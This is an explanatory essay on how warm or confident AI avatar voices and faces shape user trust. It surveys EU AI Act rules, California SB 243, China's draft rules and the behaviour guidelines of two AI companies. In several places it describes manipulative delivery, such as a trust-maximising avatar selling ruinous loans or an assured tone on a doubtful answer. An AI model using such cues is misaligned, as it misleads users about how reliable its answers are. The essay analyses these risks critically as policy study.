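In HeyGen's voice model, for example, the caption could specify a hesitant tone when the language model's confidence is low. But the system also reuses a stored summary of the voice, delivery and room for every part of a long script, to stop the voice from drifting. A voice that grew less sure halfway through a reply would count as drift. The developer would have to let the delivery vary while keeping the speaker the same.

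The model's confidence estimate also has to be accurate. If the model is confidently wrong about a drug interaction, a steady voice makes the mistake more convincing, and users who have learned to rely on tone may be worse off than users who never had that cue. Evaluators can check this by sorting answers by vocal tone and comparing how often each group is right. If the steady answers are right 93% of the time and the hesitant ones 91%, users can learn little from the hesitation about which answers to doubt.

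Hesitation may put off users who want a quick answer, and some will read it as incompetence. A sentence such as "I'm not sure about the deadline, so check it with an advice line" is easier to build and shows the user which part to doubt. Designers then only have to make sure the voice doesn't contradict the words.

### Stricter limits for health, money and children

Mistakes about health and money can do serious harm before anyone notices them, and children have less experience to help them judge an answer. A company might therefore allow an expressive avatar for recipes but require a plain one with on-screen sources for questions about medicines and loans.

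People ask a general assistant about everything, so a conversation about a recipe can turn into one about a diabetic's insulin. To change the avatar's delivery when the topic changes, the company would need software to detect the shift, and that software would make mistakes. A cheerful voice that suddenly turns flat could also act as a cue, making the next sentence sound more serious and authoritative than it deserves. Using one moderately plain delivery throughout would avoid both problems, but it would make conversations about recipes less lively.

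Age limits have a similar drawback. They depend on knowing or guessing whether a user is a child, and checking everyone's age means collecting more personal data from adults.

### The case for a pleasant avatar

The best argument against all these limits is that some people avoid tools that would help them. A person who reads with difficulty may get nothing from a page of text about housing law but follow it well when a patient voice explains it. Suppose 100 people guess whether they can get their deposits back, and 60 guess right. If a friendly avatar persuades them all to follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time instead, 30 more will have the right answer.

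When the assistant is accurate and the stakes are modest, that benefit could easily exceed the harm from extra over-reliance. It is less clear that warmth would persuade the most reluctant people. In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' study, listeners with negative attitudes toward robots gave lower trustworthiness ratings overall, not just to synthetic voices. Some of them may be wary of everyone, and a softer voice might not change that.

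Attracting people to a tool is also different from persuading them to accept a particular answer. An avatar could greet the tenant, ask about the scuffed wall in a friendly voice and help her describe it. The assistant could then show the rule, the deadline and the source as plain text. This would keep most of the avatar's approachability but remove the avatar when she decides what to believe. The delivery test could measure whether her warm first impression carries over to the text.

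### The European ban on manipulation

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies when these techniques materially distort people's behavior, or are intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has been in effect since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

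A smile on a screen is visible, so it doesn't fit the usual idea of a subliminal technique. In *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble, lawmakers describe subliminal components as stimuli "beyond human perception". The law firm Freshfields, summarizing the Commission's guidelines, gives a wider definition that includes influence people remain unaware of. In Canales and colleagues' experiment, almost no participants who chose a doctor mentioned the avatar's appearance, so a trust cue arguably meets this wider definition. But the guidelines' example is an image hidden inside another image, which is very different from a pleasant face.

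An avatar could more plausibly count as purposefully manipulative. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the guidelines do not require a human intent to deceive. Freshfields describes the category as techniques that are designed to influence behavior or objectively aim to do so, and adds that incidental manipulation may fall outside it. A lender that trained an avatar to maximize trust and used it to sell ruinous loans would risk falling within the category. If an avatar became slightly warmer while its maker tuned it for naturalness, any manipulation would look more incidental.

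The remaining conditions exclude most ordinary cases. DLA Piper reports that systems unlikely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the ban. A system may also lawfully appeal to emotion to persuade users, as long as it explains its objectives and how it works. A rise of a few percentage points in acceptance might not count as an appreciable impairment for any one user, even if it led to thousands of mistakes across all users.

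### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 has, since August 2, 2026, required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed only one part of the article, giving providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI.

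The stated purpose is close to the concern about avatars. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), disclosure should help people avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust in the content and the interactions accordingly." The guidelines aren't binding, but they are detailed about faces and voices:

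- A genuine human-sounding voice, or a profile picture of a person, makes it less obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The exemption for obvious cases applies only where almost no doubt is left.
- A human-like representation that may mislead users, or a vague word like "assistant", is not a sufficient disclosure. Neither is a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions.
- A voice assistant can announce itself at the start of a conversation. A tone or jingle alone is not enough.
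- One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the European Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings. Its examples include children, AI companions, and advice on health, finance and law.

The tenant's assistant would fall into the last group. Reminders are easy to add, but the Commission itself warns that people stop noticing repeated banners. In Long and colleagues' study, an AI caption also had no clear effect on how trustworthy people found the person in a portrait, so knowing where a face came from may not change trust much.

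Even a user who remembers the notice learns from it only that the adviser is an AI, not that it is right 80% of the time or that a letting agency runs it. The guidelines come closest to covering who runs a system when they recommend that agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, disclose whom they act for as well as what they are. People can learn something from that disclosure about whose interests the system serves, which they can't learn from an avatar's face.

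### California and China

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue.

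The law does not cover bots used only for customer service, so it would not normally apply to a bank's avatar. For companion bots, it regulates disclosure and some dangerous content, but not how warm the voice may be.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally through text, images, audio or video. Providers would have to tell users that they were talking to AI and remind them after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also bar providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The final wording may differ.

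The Chinese draft comes closer to covering trust cues than SB 243 does, because it explicitly includes sound and video and addresses how a service influences decisions. But someone would still have to show that the avatar was a trap and that the decision was unreasonable. Those terms would be hard to apply to a calm face that makes people slightly more willing to accept everything.

### What AI companies ask of their own models

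OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the assistant should not steer users by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts, should not flatter them, and should express uncertainty where it matters. An October 2025 update added that it should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The guidance on voice covers practical matters, such as keeping replies conversational, handling interruptions and using accents respectfully.

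In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. Claude should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also express no more or less confidence than it has, and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to the person's life.

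These principles would go further than any of the laws above if they were applied to a voice. An assured tone on a doubtful answer conveys more confidence than the model has. A tone that is equally warm for good and bad advice is an emotional appeal irrelevant to both. But both documents mainly guide the language model, which often has no control over the avatar. If another company connects the model to a face from a catalog, the face can smile while giving a wrong answer even if the model follows every principle.

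### A cue that isn't false

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gabrieli and colleagues in which cash machines seemed more trustworthy when they displayed pictures of trustworthy-looking people than when they displayed less trustworthy-looking ones. The pictures contain no claim about the machine that could be corrected. Avatars often work the same way, but most of the rules depend on finding something false, hidden or harmful.

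| Feature of an avatar | What could be false | Rule most likely to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-sounding voice with no disclosure | That a person is speaking | Article 50; SB 243 for companions |
| White coat and the title "Dr." | That the adviser has medical training | EU consumer law on misleading practices |
| Assured voice reading a doubtful answer | Arguably, how certain the answer is | Company principles, if the company applies them to voice |
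| Slight smile and a warm tone | Nothing | Article 5, but only if it distorts decisions and significant harm is likely |

So these laws generally don't cover cues that carry no information but aren't false. A ban on such cues would be hard to write because it would have to cover every pleasant face, and an avatar needs a face of some kind.

Lawmakers could regulate the effect instead. They could require any provider whose avatar gives medical, legal or financial advice to run the delivery test on questions chosen by an independent body, and to publish how many right and wrong answers people accept with and without the avatar. The AI Act already has a related rule that people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications, must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The Digital Omnibus postponed this rule to December 2027 for credit scoring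 and similar uses. The rule also protects the judgment of a bank's staff more than that of a customer talking to the bank's avatar.
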